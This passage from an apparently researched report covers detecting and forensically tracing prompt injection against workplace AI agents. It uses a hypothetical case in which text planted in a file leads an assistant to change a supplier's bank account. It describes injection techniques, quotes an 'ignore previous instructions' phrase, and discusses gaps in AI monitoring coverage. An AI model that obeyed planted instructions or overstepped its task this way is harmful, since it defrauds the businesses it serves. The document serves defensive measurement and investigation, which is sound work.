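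A small team can investigate thirty alerts a day, or one for every 60,000 prompts, but that rate does not show how many attacks the system missed. If attacks were as common as in the earlier example, there would be 18 a day in 1.8 million prompts. The alert rate would be the same whether the 30 alerts included all 18 attacks or none of them, and it would be lower still if the system never raised an alert.

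The number of alerts also depends on where the team sets its threshold. The notes describe adjusting the detection logic until it produces the number of alerts the team wants, so the figure may partly reflect how many the analysts can handle. It is also unclear how many of the 30 alerts were correct, because the team was still working on a way to record this. To estimate the share of attacks it misses, Salesforce would need attacks it already knew about, such as seeded attacks (harmless ones that defenders plant). The notes mention plans for such an exercise.

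The supplier fraud could easily have been one of the misses, because the assistant read only a few passages and edited one record with a tool it used every day. Measures of how much data an agent reads work best against attackers who want a lot of data.

The same problem is clearer in another Salesforce figure. During a public puzzle contest with a $1 million prize, people tried to trick Salesforce's Slackbot assistant into revealing answers. Salesforce says Slackbot faced 64,000 prompt injection attacks, of which 99.997% were blocked automatically and 0.003%, about two attacks, were left for people to catch. These shares add up to 100%, so the calculation leaves out any attack that nobody noticed.

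### Tests of detectors that read text

In a laboratory test, researchers know which inputs are attacks, so they can measure what a detector misses. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors, mostly small classifiers, and two general models acting as judges. Two of its test sets came from public collections of agent tasks, AgentDojo (office, travel, banking and messaging) and τ-bench (customer service for a shop and an airline). Liu replayed the correct tool calls with no attack present to get text that was certain to be harmless, then planted injections in the data and replayed the calls again. The third test set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers with instructions inserted.

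The first three columns of figures below give sensitivity when the detector's threshold allows a 1% false positive rate. The last two use the detector's normal threshold. Liu counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of the task's harmless tool results.

| Detector | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped |
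|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 10.6% | 28.9% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | Not reported | Not reported |

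A company that chose its detector by the BIPIA results would have picked PIGuard, which caught almost no attacks on AgentDojo. PIGuard also classified a tool result reading "Password updated." as an attack with complete confidence. It scored well on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. The attacks in Liu's test were not in that data, but they came from the same source and were placed in the same kinds of text. Horizon-Labs was trained on injections planted in documents and tool results, and it did best on both sets of agent tasks, though neither set was in its training data.

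False positive rates carried over from one set of agent tasks to the other much better than sensitivity did. They are easier for a company to measure, since it has plenty of its own harmless tool results. Rates on ordinary prose are a poor substitute for rates on tool results. ProtectAI v2, another classifier in the comparison, flagged 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo results.

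Even the best detectors in the table are not accurate enough to find rare attacks on their own. If 10 in a million tool results were attacks, a detector that caught 82.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate would raise about 8 true alerts and 10,000 false ones. Horizon-Labs did better at its normal threshold, with no false alarms in 339 harmless AgentDojo results. But a detector that flags 0.9% of harmless results in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 339. To show with similar confidence that the false positive rate was below 1 in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless results with no false alarms. Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7% of the harmless results in τ-bench, which has more of them than AgentDojo.

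Detectors' accuracy also depends on the length of the text. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine detectors on long documents, using one style of attack that poses as an authority. When the documents were academic papers to be reviewed, three detectors flagged every harmless paper and two missed every attack. Prompt Guard 2 caught all the attacks but also flagged 75% of the harmless papers, and it flagged 95% of harmless emails to be summarized. In Liu's test, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.6% of harmless AgentDojo results and none from τ-bench. The detector's settings may have differed between the two tests, but a company that uses it on whole contracts can't rely on results from short database records.

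Harmless text about security is another common source of false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) describe a detector that scored above 0.98 on F1, a combined measure of precision and sensitivity with a maximum of 1, when tested on inputs from the same collection as its training data. But it flagged about a third of harmless, security-related prompts from public sources. Training detectors on extra harmless examples that looked like attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but left most of those on the public prompts. The public prompts were meant to be difficult, so a third is not an estimate for ordinary office traffic. It might be closer to the rate for the manufacturer's IT department, whose staff often write about attacks.

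### Tests of detectors that read an agent's actions

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) looked at eleven earlier evaluations of detectors that work from an agent's tool calls. In the test sets that mixed attacks and harmless sessions, between 16% and 86% of the samples were attacks or other anomalies. Precision (the share of alerts that are real) measured on such a set is a poor guide to precision at a company where attacks are rare. Abbasi and colleagues therefore calculated what precision would be if 2% of sessions were attacks. AgentDrift, in the table below, is a set of machine-written records of agents at work.

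| Detector | Test set | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Real alerts if 2% of sessions are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model of tools and behaviour | AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Neural network reading the order of calls | AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
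| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

An attack rate of 2% is 2,000 times the rate in the earlier example. If only 10 sessions in a million were attacks, as in that example, the best result in the table would drop from one in three alerts being real to about one in 4,300.

The share of alerts that are real also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The simple statistical model flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions but 38.7% of the harmless sessions in AgentDrift designed to look suspicious. At the 2% attack rate, 11.7% of a company's alerts would be real if all its harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if they were all the suspicious-looking kind.

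One detector in the study, which read the full text of each session, caught 76% of the attacks in AgentDrift and flagged none of the harmless sessions. But it had partly learned how the data was made. For example, the word "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary sessions in the training data and only 5% of attacked ones. When Abbasi and colleagues tried the detector on AgentDojo, it ranked attacks above harmless sessions only about half the time. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance there. AlignmentCheck, which had not been trained on either set, worked on both, although Meta had used AgentDojo when evaluating it.

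These results suggest that a judge is the better choice for a company that has few examples of attacks on its own systems and can handle the false alerts. Detection rates in all these tests would fall against attackers who adapted to the detector.

### Detection as one layer

People who build these defences mostly accept the figures but reply that a detector doesn't have to work alone. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. Liu describes a detector as a filter to combine with defences that limit what untrusted text can do, for example by keeping it away from the part that plans the agent's actions. These limits don't depend on recognising an attack, so the base-rate problem doesn't apply to them.

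The reply is good when the other layers exist. If the manufacturer had required a phone call before any change of bank details, it could have tolerated a detector that missed a third of attacks. But the assistant was allowed to make the change on its own, so any attack on supplier records that got past the detector would have succeeded.

Other layers also reduce the harm from false alerts. An alert that only delays a change of bank details until the next morning, or requires the clerk to confirm it, can be wrong much more often than one that an analyst has to investigate. The company can also store weak alerts without sending them to anyone. A low score on one passage would have meant nothing on the day of the edit, but after the supplier's letter arrived, investigators could have used it to decide which file to open first.

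## What can be concluded when no attack has been detected?

The manufacturer's security team checked for alerts a week before the payment and found none. That was some evidence that nobody had attacked the assistant, since an attack might have triggered an alert. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the company was to notice an attack.

### The chance of noticing an attack

A company notices an attack only if the attack falls where the company keeps records, a detector flags it, and someone acts on the alert. If *d* is the chance that all of this happens, then

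*d* = *c* × *s* × *r*

Here *c* is the share of attacks that happen where records exist, *s* is the detector's sensitivity to those attacks, and *r* is the chance that someone acts on an alert about a real attack.

*Missing data as data* explains the effect of coverage with an example about burglaries. If 99% of a city's people answer a survey and none of them report a burglary, burglary is at least rare there. If only 10% answer and none report one, the other 90% could still have had many burglaries.

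Suppose 80% of the attacks the manufacturer might face would leave usable records, its detector flags 70% of those, and its analysts act on 90% of alerts about real attacks. Then *d* is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.50. The company would miss about half of all attacks, even though each individual figure is fairly high. If the alerts went to a mailbox that nobody read, *r* and *d* would both be zero, and a year without reported attacks would not be evidence that none had happened, however good the detector was.

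### How likely is an unseen attack?

Suppose that attackers hit 300 of 1,000 companies in the manufacturer's position once each during the year. With *d* at 0.504, about 151 of the 300 detect the attack and 149 don't. Together with the 700 companies that weren't attacked, that makes 849 companies with no detected attack, of which 149 (about 18%) were attacked.

In general, if *p* is the probability of an attack before anyone looks at the alerts, the probability of an unseen attack after silence is

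*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*]

The numerator is the chance that an attack happened and the company missed it. The denominator adds the chance that there was no attack, which is the other reason none might be detected. In the example, detecting nothing lowers the probability of an attack from 30% to about 18%, but a finance director would probably still want someone to check the supplier records.

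| Chance of noticing an attack (*d*) | If *p* was 5% | If *p* was 30% | If *p* was 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.0% | 25.5% | 65.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 17.6% | 53.8% |
| 0.8 | 1.0% | 7.9% | 31.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 10.4% |

*p* is the hardest number to supply, because nobody has good figures for how often attackers target companies' internal assistants. A simpler form of the formula keeps *p* separate, so that detecting no attack multiplies the odds that one occurred by 1 − *d*. If *d* is 0.5, odds of 3 to 7 become 1.5 to 7. People who disagree about how common attacks are can still agree that the odds halve, and a company can publish *d* and let readers choose *p*.

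Veterinary scientists have used similar reasoning for about four decades to decide whether a country's cattle are free of a disease. In a review of methods for showing that a population is free of infection, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) describe the task as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". Their calculation also includes the chance that surveillance reports no disease when there is none. They note that most studies set this chance to 1, because vets follow up any positive test in a disease-free country until they confirm it or rule it out.

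The formula above also assumes that "no attack detected" means analysts examined the alerts and found no real attack among them, so it doesn't apply to a company with 1,000 unread alerts.

Meletis and colleagues also describe how to decide how much to spend on surveillance, by multiplying the chance of missing an infection by the cost of missing it. At the start of the year, the manufacturer's chance of suffering an attack and missing it is 0.3 × 0.496, or about 15%. If a missed attack costs $400,000, the expected loss is about $60,000. Raising the detector's sensitivity from 70% to 90% would reduce that to about $42,000, so the improvement would be worth up to about $17,000 a year, provided that noticing an attack in time prevents the loss.

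### Attacks that gather where records are missing

The most doubtful assumption in the example is that *c*, the share of attacks that the company records, is 0.8. The company can measure the share of its traffic that it records, but this can differ greatly from *c*.

Suppose the company records 80% of its traffic and half of all attacks fall in the other 20%. Then *c* is 0.5, *d* drops to about 0.32, and the chance that an attack occurred although none was detected rises to about 23%. If four-fifths of the attacks fall in the unrecorded traffic, the chance is about 27%, barely lower than the 30% the company started with.

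There are good reasons to expect attacks to cluster where logging is missing. An attacker who knows which requests aren't logged will use them. An attacker who doesn't know may still end up on an unlogged system, because these systems are often unsecured too, like a trial project that a department forgot to switch off. Some attacks also prevent their own logging. The employee who asked Copilot to summarize a confidential file without linking to it would have hidden the evidence with that same request.

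Meletis and colleagues list similar assumptions in animal surveillance: every animal is equally likely to be infected and equally likely to be tested. They write that these assumptions usually fail, but that surveillance can benefit from the differences by testing the animals most at risk first. The manufacturer could likewise give priority to recording every request that leads to a change of bank details over recording requests to draft a birthday message.

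The three factors can also depend on each other. An attack that barely triggers the detector probably also looks unremarkable to an analyst, so *r* will be lower for subtle attacks than for obvious ones. Multiplying the factors is correct only if the company measures *s* on attacks that its records cover and *r* on the alerts those attacks produce. A vendor's published sensitivity doesn't meet this condition, because it describes different attacks on a different system.

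A company is much less likely to miss every attempt in a series if its chances of noticing each one are independent. If an attacker makes ten attempts and the company has an independent 50% chance of noticing each, it will miss all ten only about once in 1,000 times. But if the attacker sends the same file ten times, the detector will probably treat every copy alike, so the company has about a 50% chance of missing all ten.

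### Zero detections in many interactions

The formula deals with one possible attack. A company may also want to know how common attacks could be in a large volume of traffic if it has detected none.

Suppose a share *q* of interactions are attacks. The chance that a given interaction is an attack that the company notices is *qd*, so the chance of noticing none in *n* independent interactions is (1 − *qd*)^*n*. When *qd* is small, this is close to e^(−*nqd*), which falls to 5% when *nqd* is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the attack rate is therefore about

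3 / (*n* × *d*)

If no attacks are detected in 100,000 interactions and the probability *d* of detecting an attack is 0.5, the upper bound on the attack rate is 6 per 100,000. If the true rate were higher, the chance of detecting no attacks would be less than 5%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is standard in medicine, where researchers usually leave out *d* because they assume they would notice the event. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the 95% upper bound on its rate is 1 in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

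For the manufacturer, a bound of 6 per 100,000 is not very reassuring. It is six times the rate in the earlier example of 10 attacks per million, in which most alerts were false. To lower the bound to 10 per million, the company would need 600,000 interactions in which it detected no attack, or 300,000 if it could detect every attack.

The bound can be high just because a company has little data, so it is not an estimate of how many attacks took place. A company that has used its assistant only 1,000 times, for example, gets a bound of 6 per 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns of the same problem with medicines, where the rule can make unobserved side effects seem more frequent than they are.

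The interactions also have to be independent, and interactions with an assistant often aren't. Suppose the 100,000 interactions consisted of staff asking repeatedly about the same 1,000 documents. A planted instruction that the detector missed the first time would probably get past it every time. The company would in effect have 1,000 observations, one for each document, and could conclude only that fewer than about 6 in 1,000 documents contain an attack.

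### Measuring coverage

To measure *c*, a company first needs an inventory of the AI systems it runs. The IT department's list is a start, but it will leave out systems that other people set up. Invoices from model providers, access keys, network records and staff expense claims can reveal some of these. For each system, the inventory should include what the model can read and which tools it can call, because an attack can enter or do damage there.

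The next step is to test which events reach the log, using the method that exposed the gaps in Copilot's audit log. The manufacturer could ask a question containing an unusual phrase or edit a fictitious supplier's record, then search for the entry. The entry must have enough detail to be useful. A record that a tool call succeeded would not have helped the manufacturer much without the account number. The tests need repeating because events can go missing from a log again after a fix, as they did with Copilot Studio.

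The company then has to weight the results by where it expects attacks. In this invented inventory for the manufacturer, the last column gives the security team's judgement.

| System | Share of AI traffic | Test events that reached the log | Expected share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff assistant | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Customer chatbot | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Programming agent | 8% | 75% | 20% |
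| Staff's personal AI accounts | 2% | 0% | 10% |

Coverage is 89% when weighted by traffic and 80%, the figure in the worked example, when weighted by expected attacks. The personal accounts hardly affect the first number, but they account for half of the gap in the second. The attack weights are guesses, so the company should try others. If it expected 30% of attacks to go through personal accounts, *c* could be at most 70%.

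Monitoring coverage can be hard to measure precisely, even at a large AI company. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), a report published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimated how much of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring. According to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026), the estimate was roughly 75% to 94% for one group of agents and 99.2% for another.

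OpenAI had earlier reported a much smaller gap, with less than 0.1% of traffic outside its monitoring, mostly in bespoke or local set-ups, according to IT Brief UK. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because they may cover different agents and periods. But anyone who uses a coverage figure to interpret a lack of detected attacks needs to know what it is a percentage of. "Eligible" also claims less than "monitored", since eligible traffic can go unchecked when a monitor fails.

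Cross reports that METR advises companies to account for every use of their models and compare the total with the monitor's own logs. This is a stronger check than testing individual events because it can reveal traffic that nobody thought to test. It works well for an AI company, which runs the computers its models use. The manufacturer could do something similar with its providers' bills, but it would receive no bill for an assistant that an employee uses through a free personal account.

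### Measuring sensitivity with seeded attacks

The alerts a company gets in real use, such as Salesforce's 30 a day, don't show how many attacks its detector missed. OpenAI has a system that watches its internal agents for misbehaviour. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure the share of misbehaviour this system misses in open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests.

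Comparing a detector's results with the cases employees noticed themselves cannot reveal cases that both missed. If the detector flags every case the employees noticed, it has found at least as much as they did, but they may have noticed only the obvious cases.

Seeded attacks avoid this, because the company knows how many it planted. The manufacturer could create a fictitious supplier with no invoices, then save a file in the document store containing an instruction to change that supplier's bank account. If the assistant follows the instruction, nobody loses money. The analysts shouldn't know about the test, or they will read their alerts more carefully than usual. Afterwards, the company has to remove the files and any notes the assistant saved from them.

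Suppose the company plants 20 such attacks and its detector finds all 20. A detector with a true sensitivity of *s* would find them all with probability *s*^20, which is about 5% when *s* is 86%. The result therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a sensitivity of at least about 86%. It is not enough to show that the sensitivity is 95% or higher.

| Seeded attacks found | Sensitivity supported at 95% confidence |
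|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | At least 55% |
| 10 of 10 | At least 74% |
| 19 of 20 | At least 78% |
| 20 of 20 | At least 86% |
| 59 of 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 of 299 | At least 99% |

A company can also follow each seeded attack to the end and measure *d* directly. Suppose it plants 40 attacks across its systems, in roughly the places where it expects real ones. The log captures usable records of 32, the detector flags 22 of those, and the analysts act on 20 of the 22 alerts. Then *c* is 0.80, *s* is 0.69, *r* is 0.91, and *d* is 20 out of 40, or 0.50. The separate figures show where attacks get lost, which here is most often at the detector.

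With only 40 planted attacks, the true value of *d* could be as low as about 0.36. The chance that an attack happened when none was detected would then be about 21.5%, compared with 18% when *d* is 0.5. The difference is modest, so even a rough measurement of *d* is worth having. A company that has never planted an attack can't rule out a *d* close to zero.

Few organisations publish such figures. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, names only Anthropic and OpenAI as having published information about offline monitoring, in which a company reviews its agents' actions after the event. It recommends that companies report the share of model outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, and the share of those that the reviewer escalates. These correspond closely to *c*, *s* and *r*. GovAI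 also wants companies to report how long detection takes. This delay matters because a log can show no alerts for a recent attack simply because they have not arrived yet.

GovAI adds that the results are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. This dependence is the main weakness of seeding. The people who write the test attacks usually know what the detector looks for, and an instruction that begins "ignore previous instructions" is easy to write and to catch. The calculation behind the 86% figure assumes that the 20 attacks are a random sample of what real attackers would do, and no company can obtain such a sample.

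### Many attacks or many kinds of attack

Defenders can enlarge a small sample by planting more attacks, and a language model can write thousands in an afternoon. But a November 2026 study of automated red-teaming, in which defenders attack their own system to find its weaknesses, suggests the number of attacks can be misleading.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two tools that learn to write prompt injections. Both tools attacked a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33% of the tasks and collected 4,282 working attacks. PISmith succeeded on 69% and collected 7,132. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tested both copies on 40 new tasks, using three attack methods that neither copy had seen. The most effective method hijacked the copy trained on the smaller collection in 11 tasks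 and the copy trained on the larger one in 19.

He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. The last two columns give the number of hijacked tasks out of 40, again under the most effective attack.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewarded for good results | 11 | 19 |
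| Qwen3-4B, copying good examples | 6 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded for good results | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying good examples | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but three of the four differences were only one or two tasks. For Llama, the two collections were nearly the same size (1,671 and 1,783 attacks), so those results are a poor test of whether a larger collection helps. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen model. The results show that thousands of extra attacks did not reliably improve the defence, but not that extra attacks make a defence worse.

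The likely explanation is that the tools kept finding the same attack. A tool rewarded for each success tends to repeat a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete. Both tools had features meant to encourage variety, but these depended on differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool could satisfy such checks by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

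He and colleagues tested this explanation by having a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, then grouping the descriptions into techniques. A second model graded how fully those techniques explained a separate set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped rising early in training. The researchers' own tool, which gets an extra reward for a working attack that uses a new technique, reached about 0.6. Models trained with their full method were hijacked in at most 10% of the 40 tasks, even by attackers that kept rewriting their text. But the method also changed how the models learned, so this result can't be attributed entirely to the variety of attacks.

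The study was about training a model, but the same problem arises when a company measures a detector. Suppose the company plants 1,000 attacks, all of them rewordings of five techniques, and the detector finds every one. If these count as 1,000 independent tests, they support a sensitivity of at least 99.7%. But if the detector's success depends only on the technique, the company has run only five independent tests, which support a sensitivity of at least 55%. The right lower bound is probably somewhere between, since wording also affects many detectors.

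For the manufacturer, 20 attacks that use 20 techniques would therefore be more useful than 1,000 copies of the supplier's file with different company names. They could include an instruction in another language, one disguised as an entry in a task list, one split between two documents, and a false account number with no instruction. An attacker needs to find only one technique that the detector misses, so the manufacturer should also report results by technique. A detector could find 90% of attacks overall and still miss every attack that involves two documents.

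### "No evidence of exploitation"

Companies often say they have "no evidence of exploitation" when they announce that they have fixed a security flaw. This can mean that investigators searched complete records with a tested method and found nothing. It is also true if they searched only the few records that were left, or if nobody searched at all. For five weeks after the edit, the manufacturer could truthfully have told its suppliers the same thing.

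When a medical study reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The same questions apply, with little change, to a software company's statement that it has detected no attack.

Suppose a flaw in an AI service was open for 150 days, and the provider puts the chance that someone exploited it at 10%. The provider keeps logs for 30 days. It searches them as soon as it has fixed the flaw, using a method that would find 90% of the attacks recorded in them, and investigates every match. If an attack was equally likely on any day, *c* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.18. Finding nothing lowers the chance of exploitation from 10% to about 8%. With logs for all 150 days, *d* would be 0.9 and the chance would fall to about 1%, but the provider could publish the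 same statement that it had found no attack.

Attacks may not be spread evenly over time. Thirty days of logs would cover most of them if attackers learned of the flaw only in the last month, but might cover none if one attacker found it early and used it quietly.

A provider may also rely on the fact that no customer has reported an attack. Medical regulators advise against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Voluntary reports are even less informative about prompt injection, because a successful attack can leave the customer with a normal-looking answer and no reason to complain.

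A more useful statement would give the dates and systems searched, the kinds of record used, the share of customers whose records were missing, and how many test attacks the same search found. Microsoft told Fortune that EchoLeak had affected no customers, but gave none of these details. Publishing them need not reveal anything about individual customers or, once the flaw is fixed, help an attacker.

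The provider can still produce the last of those figures after the event by adding test attacks to a copy of its old logs and running the search again. Finding 20 exact copies of the original malicious email would show only that the search works on that email. The provider would need to try versions with different wording, different hiding places and different destinations for the stolen data, because an attacker who found the flaw independently would not have written the same email as the researchers who reported it.

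## Can investigators prove manipulation after the fact?

When the supplier's letter arrives, the manufacturer's investigators have a wrong account number, a bank transfer and whatever records the company kept. To prove that someone manipulated the assistant, they have to show that the planted text was in the model's input, that the text caused the edit, and that an attacker put it there.

| Claim | Best evidence in the supplier case | What could still be true |
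|---|---|---|
| The text was in the model's input | The endpoint log, or a retrieval log with the exact passage | The model ignored the text, and the edit had another cause |
| The text caused the edit | The same account number in the passage and the tool call; reruns with and without the passage | The company's own testers wrote the text and forgot to remove it |
| An attacker put it there | The email that brought the file, the store's upload record, the bank account's owner | The account's owner is a go-between who doesn't know who sent the file |

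The assistant's own records might identify the employee who saved the file, but they contain little evidence about who wrote it. Investigators have to identify the author using evidence from mail servers, the supplier and the bank. If an intruder had taken over the supplier's mailbox, an honest supplier would appear as the sender. Hidden instructions aren't always hostile. Google's search of the web also found pranks and helpful guidance for agents. But an instruction to pay a supplier through an account the supplier doesn't own is much harder to explain innocently.

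Most research on tracing deals with causation, which is harder to establish than presence.

### Three ways to look for the cause

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier tracing methods into three strategies: following data links, scoring the passages in the input, and removing a passage to see what changes.

Investigators follow data links by drawing a graph of the agent's steps, connecting each step to the ones whose results it used, and tracing back from the harmful act. In the supplier case, the link is the account number, which appears in the passage and then in the tool call. This method works badly when the attacker's instruction leads to acts that use no data from the instruction. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent that downloads a software release and reads a hidden instruction on the release page. The agent then registers the attacker's access key,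 reads some email and wipes its own memory. The tool calls for reading email and wiping memory have no arguments, so they contain no data that investigators could trace to the page.

Scoring methods rate each passage in the model's input by how much it contributed to the output. They can pick out the supplier's file from twenty others, but they don't show how several harmful acts are connected.

Removal is the most direct test of a cause. Investigators take a passage out, run the model again and see whether the harmful act disappears. In its simplest form, called leave-one-out, the score of a passage *C* is

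P(output | all passages) − P(output | all passages except *C*)

Removing one passage at a time can fail when either of two passages would have been enough to produce the output. If the employee had saved the supplier's file twice and the search had returned both copies, removing one would change little, so both would score close to zero. Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this by averaging a passage's effect over every possible combination of the others. But 20 passages have more than a million combinations, so in practice investigators have to estimate the average from a sample.

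Removing text can also lead investigators to blame innocent text. If they removed the clerk's question, the edit would probably disappear, because the assistant would have had no reason to open the file.

### Why reruns are weaker than they look

A model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the assistant follows the planted instruction in a quarter of runs. Investigators who rerun the clerk's request twice with the passage included have a 56% chance of seeing no edit, and might wrongly conclude that the passage was harmless.

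Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, found only one run suitable for a removal test among 694 runs of agents doing simulated banking tasks. They reran it twice unchanged and twice with the suspected text removed. The harmful act did not recur in any of the four reruns, so the test couldn't show whether the text had mattered. They had set the temperature to zero, but this does not guarantee that a model on a provider's servers will produce the same output each time.

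More reruns help show whether the passage caused the edit. Suppose the assistant makes the edit in 5 of 20 runs with the passage and in none of 20 without it. If the passage made no difference, all five edits would fall in the runs with the passage only about 2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation.

Even then, reruns show how the model tends to behave, and investigators have to infer from that what caused a single event. Suppose many reruns show that the assistant makes the edit 25% of the time with the passage and 1% of the time without it. If the passage never prevents an edit, about 1 in 25 of the edits made with the passage present would have happened anyway, so the chance that the passage caused the edit under investigation is about 96%.

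These calculations assume that investigators can still run the same model. By the time the supplier writes, the provider may have retired that version or updated it under the same name. A successor with better training against prompt injection might ignore the instruction every time, but that would be poor evidence that the earlier model had ignored it. A company can keep the old version if it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, but usually can't if it rents one. The investigators also need the old system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieved passages, and a copy of the finance database so that the rerun does no harm if the attack succeeds.

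### How AgentTracer works

AgentTracer tries to show which text led to an act without rerunning the agent. It treats an injection as a change of purpose, in which the agent stops doing what the user asked and starts doing something else. Investigators give it the agent's logs and one suspicious act, such as a changed account number. It then works through four steps:

1. It finds the tool call that matches the act, and cuts out the part of the log between that call and the user request before it. If several calls match, it tries the newest first.
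2. It builds a graph of the agent's decisions. The user's request is the starting point, each web page, email or file that a successful tool call produced is a node, and each operation is a link. To draw the links, a language model reads the reasoning the agent recorded before each call and extracts which items the agent was relying on.
3. It works out what the user authorised. The language model divides the request into steps and assigns each to one of 11 kinds of operation, such as reading, updating or sending something. A prepared knowledge base adds the supporting operations each kind normally needs. AgentTracer then checks the action, the target and any conditions of each tool call, and marks the call as a departure if it doesn't fit any step.
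4. Starting from the item that the suspicious act changed, it follows the departures backwards until there are no earlier ones. If the trail ends at material from outside, it reports an injection and the log line where that material entered. If the trail ends anywhere else, it does not report an injection.

A request to summarise a supplier's terms would authorise the AI system to find and read the file containing them. If the system also updated a supplier record, investigators would count that as a departure from the request and trace the edit back to the file.

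Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, 300 from each of two public collections. They mixed the attacks into five months of records from OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. These records contained 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 harmless tool calls. AgentTracer identified the exact log line where the injection occurred in 565 of the 600 cases (94.17%). On average, it recovered about 90% of the malicious tool calls in an attack, and about 94% of the calls it reported were malicious.

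On a separate sample of 100 attacks, it found the injection point in 94. The best of five earlier tracing methods found 76 and the worst found 40. Codex itself, given the logs and asked to investigate, found 70. Some of the earlier tools had no complete public version, so the researchers rebuilt them from published descriptions, and the originals might have done better.

### Where AgentTracer would struggle

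Investigators can use the method only once they know of a suspicious act, so it could not have helped the manufacturer during the five weeks when nobody knew that the account number was wrong.

All 600 test cases were real attacks, so the 94.17% does not measure how often AgentTracer would blame an injection for an agent's own mistake. Yao and colleagues tested the authorisation check alone on 100 logs without attacks. The check wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate links (3.5%) as departures from the request. It also correctly marked 25 links where the agent had departed from the request without being attacked. If an agent makes such a mistake just after reading an outside document, the trail could lead to that document and look like an injection, and an employee could be wrongly accused of planting it.

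AgentTracer also relies on the agent's recorded reasoning. When the researchers replaced the graph of decisions with one that linked each call to the next, accuracy on another 100 attacks fell from 91% to 74%. They expect a similar loss with agents that record no reasoning. Many providers withhold some or all of this reasoning from customers, and a model's written reasons may not match what influenced it. AgentTracer reduces the risk of a mismatch by ignoring any stated intention that didn't lead to a successful tool call.

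The manufacturer's application puts retrieved passages in the same message as the clerk's question. If AgentTracer took the whole message as the clerk's request, it might treat the attacker's instruction as authorised by the clerk and mark the edit as legitimate.

AgentTracer could also miss poisoned documents that contain no instructions. When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, AgentTracer treats the file as a legitimate source for the payee and the amount, so a payment to a false account number in a forged bill would match the request.

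Investigators must join the logs of two sessions to trace memory poisoning. In an exploratory test on 45 such cases, AgentTracer found the injection point more than 85% of the time, but the researchers consider the sample too small for a general conclusion.

### Scoring passages with AttnTrace

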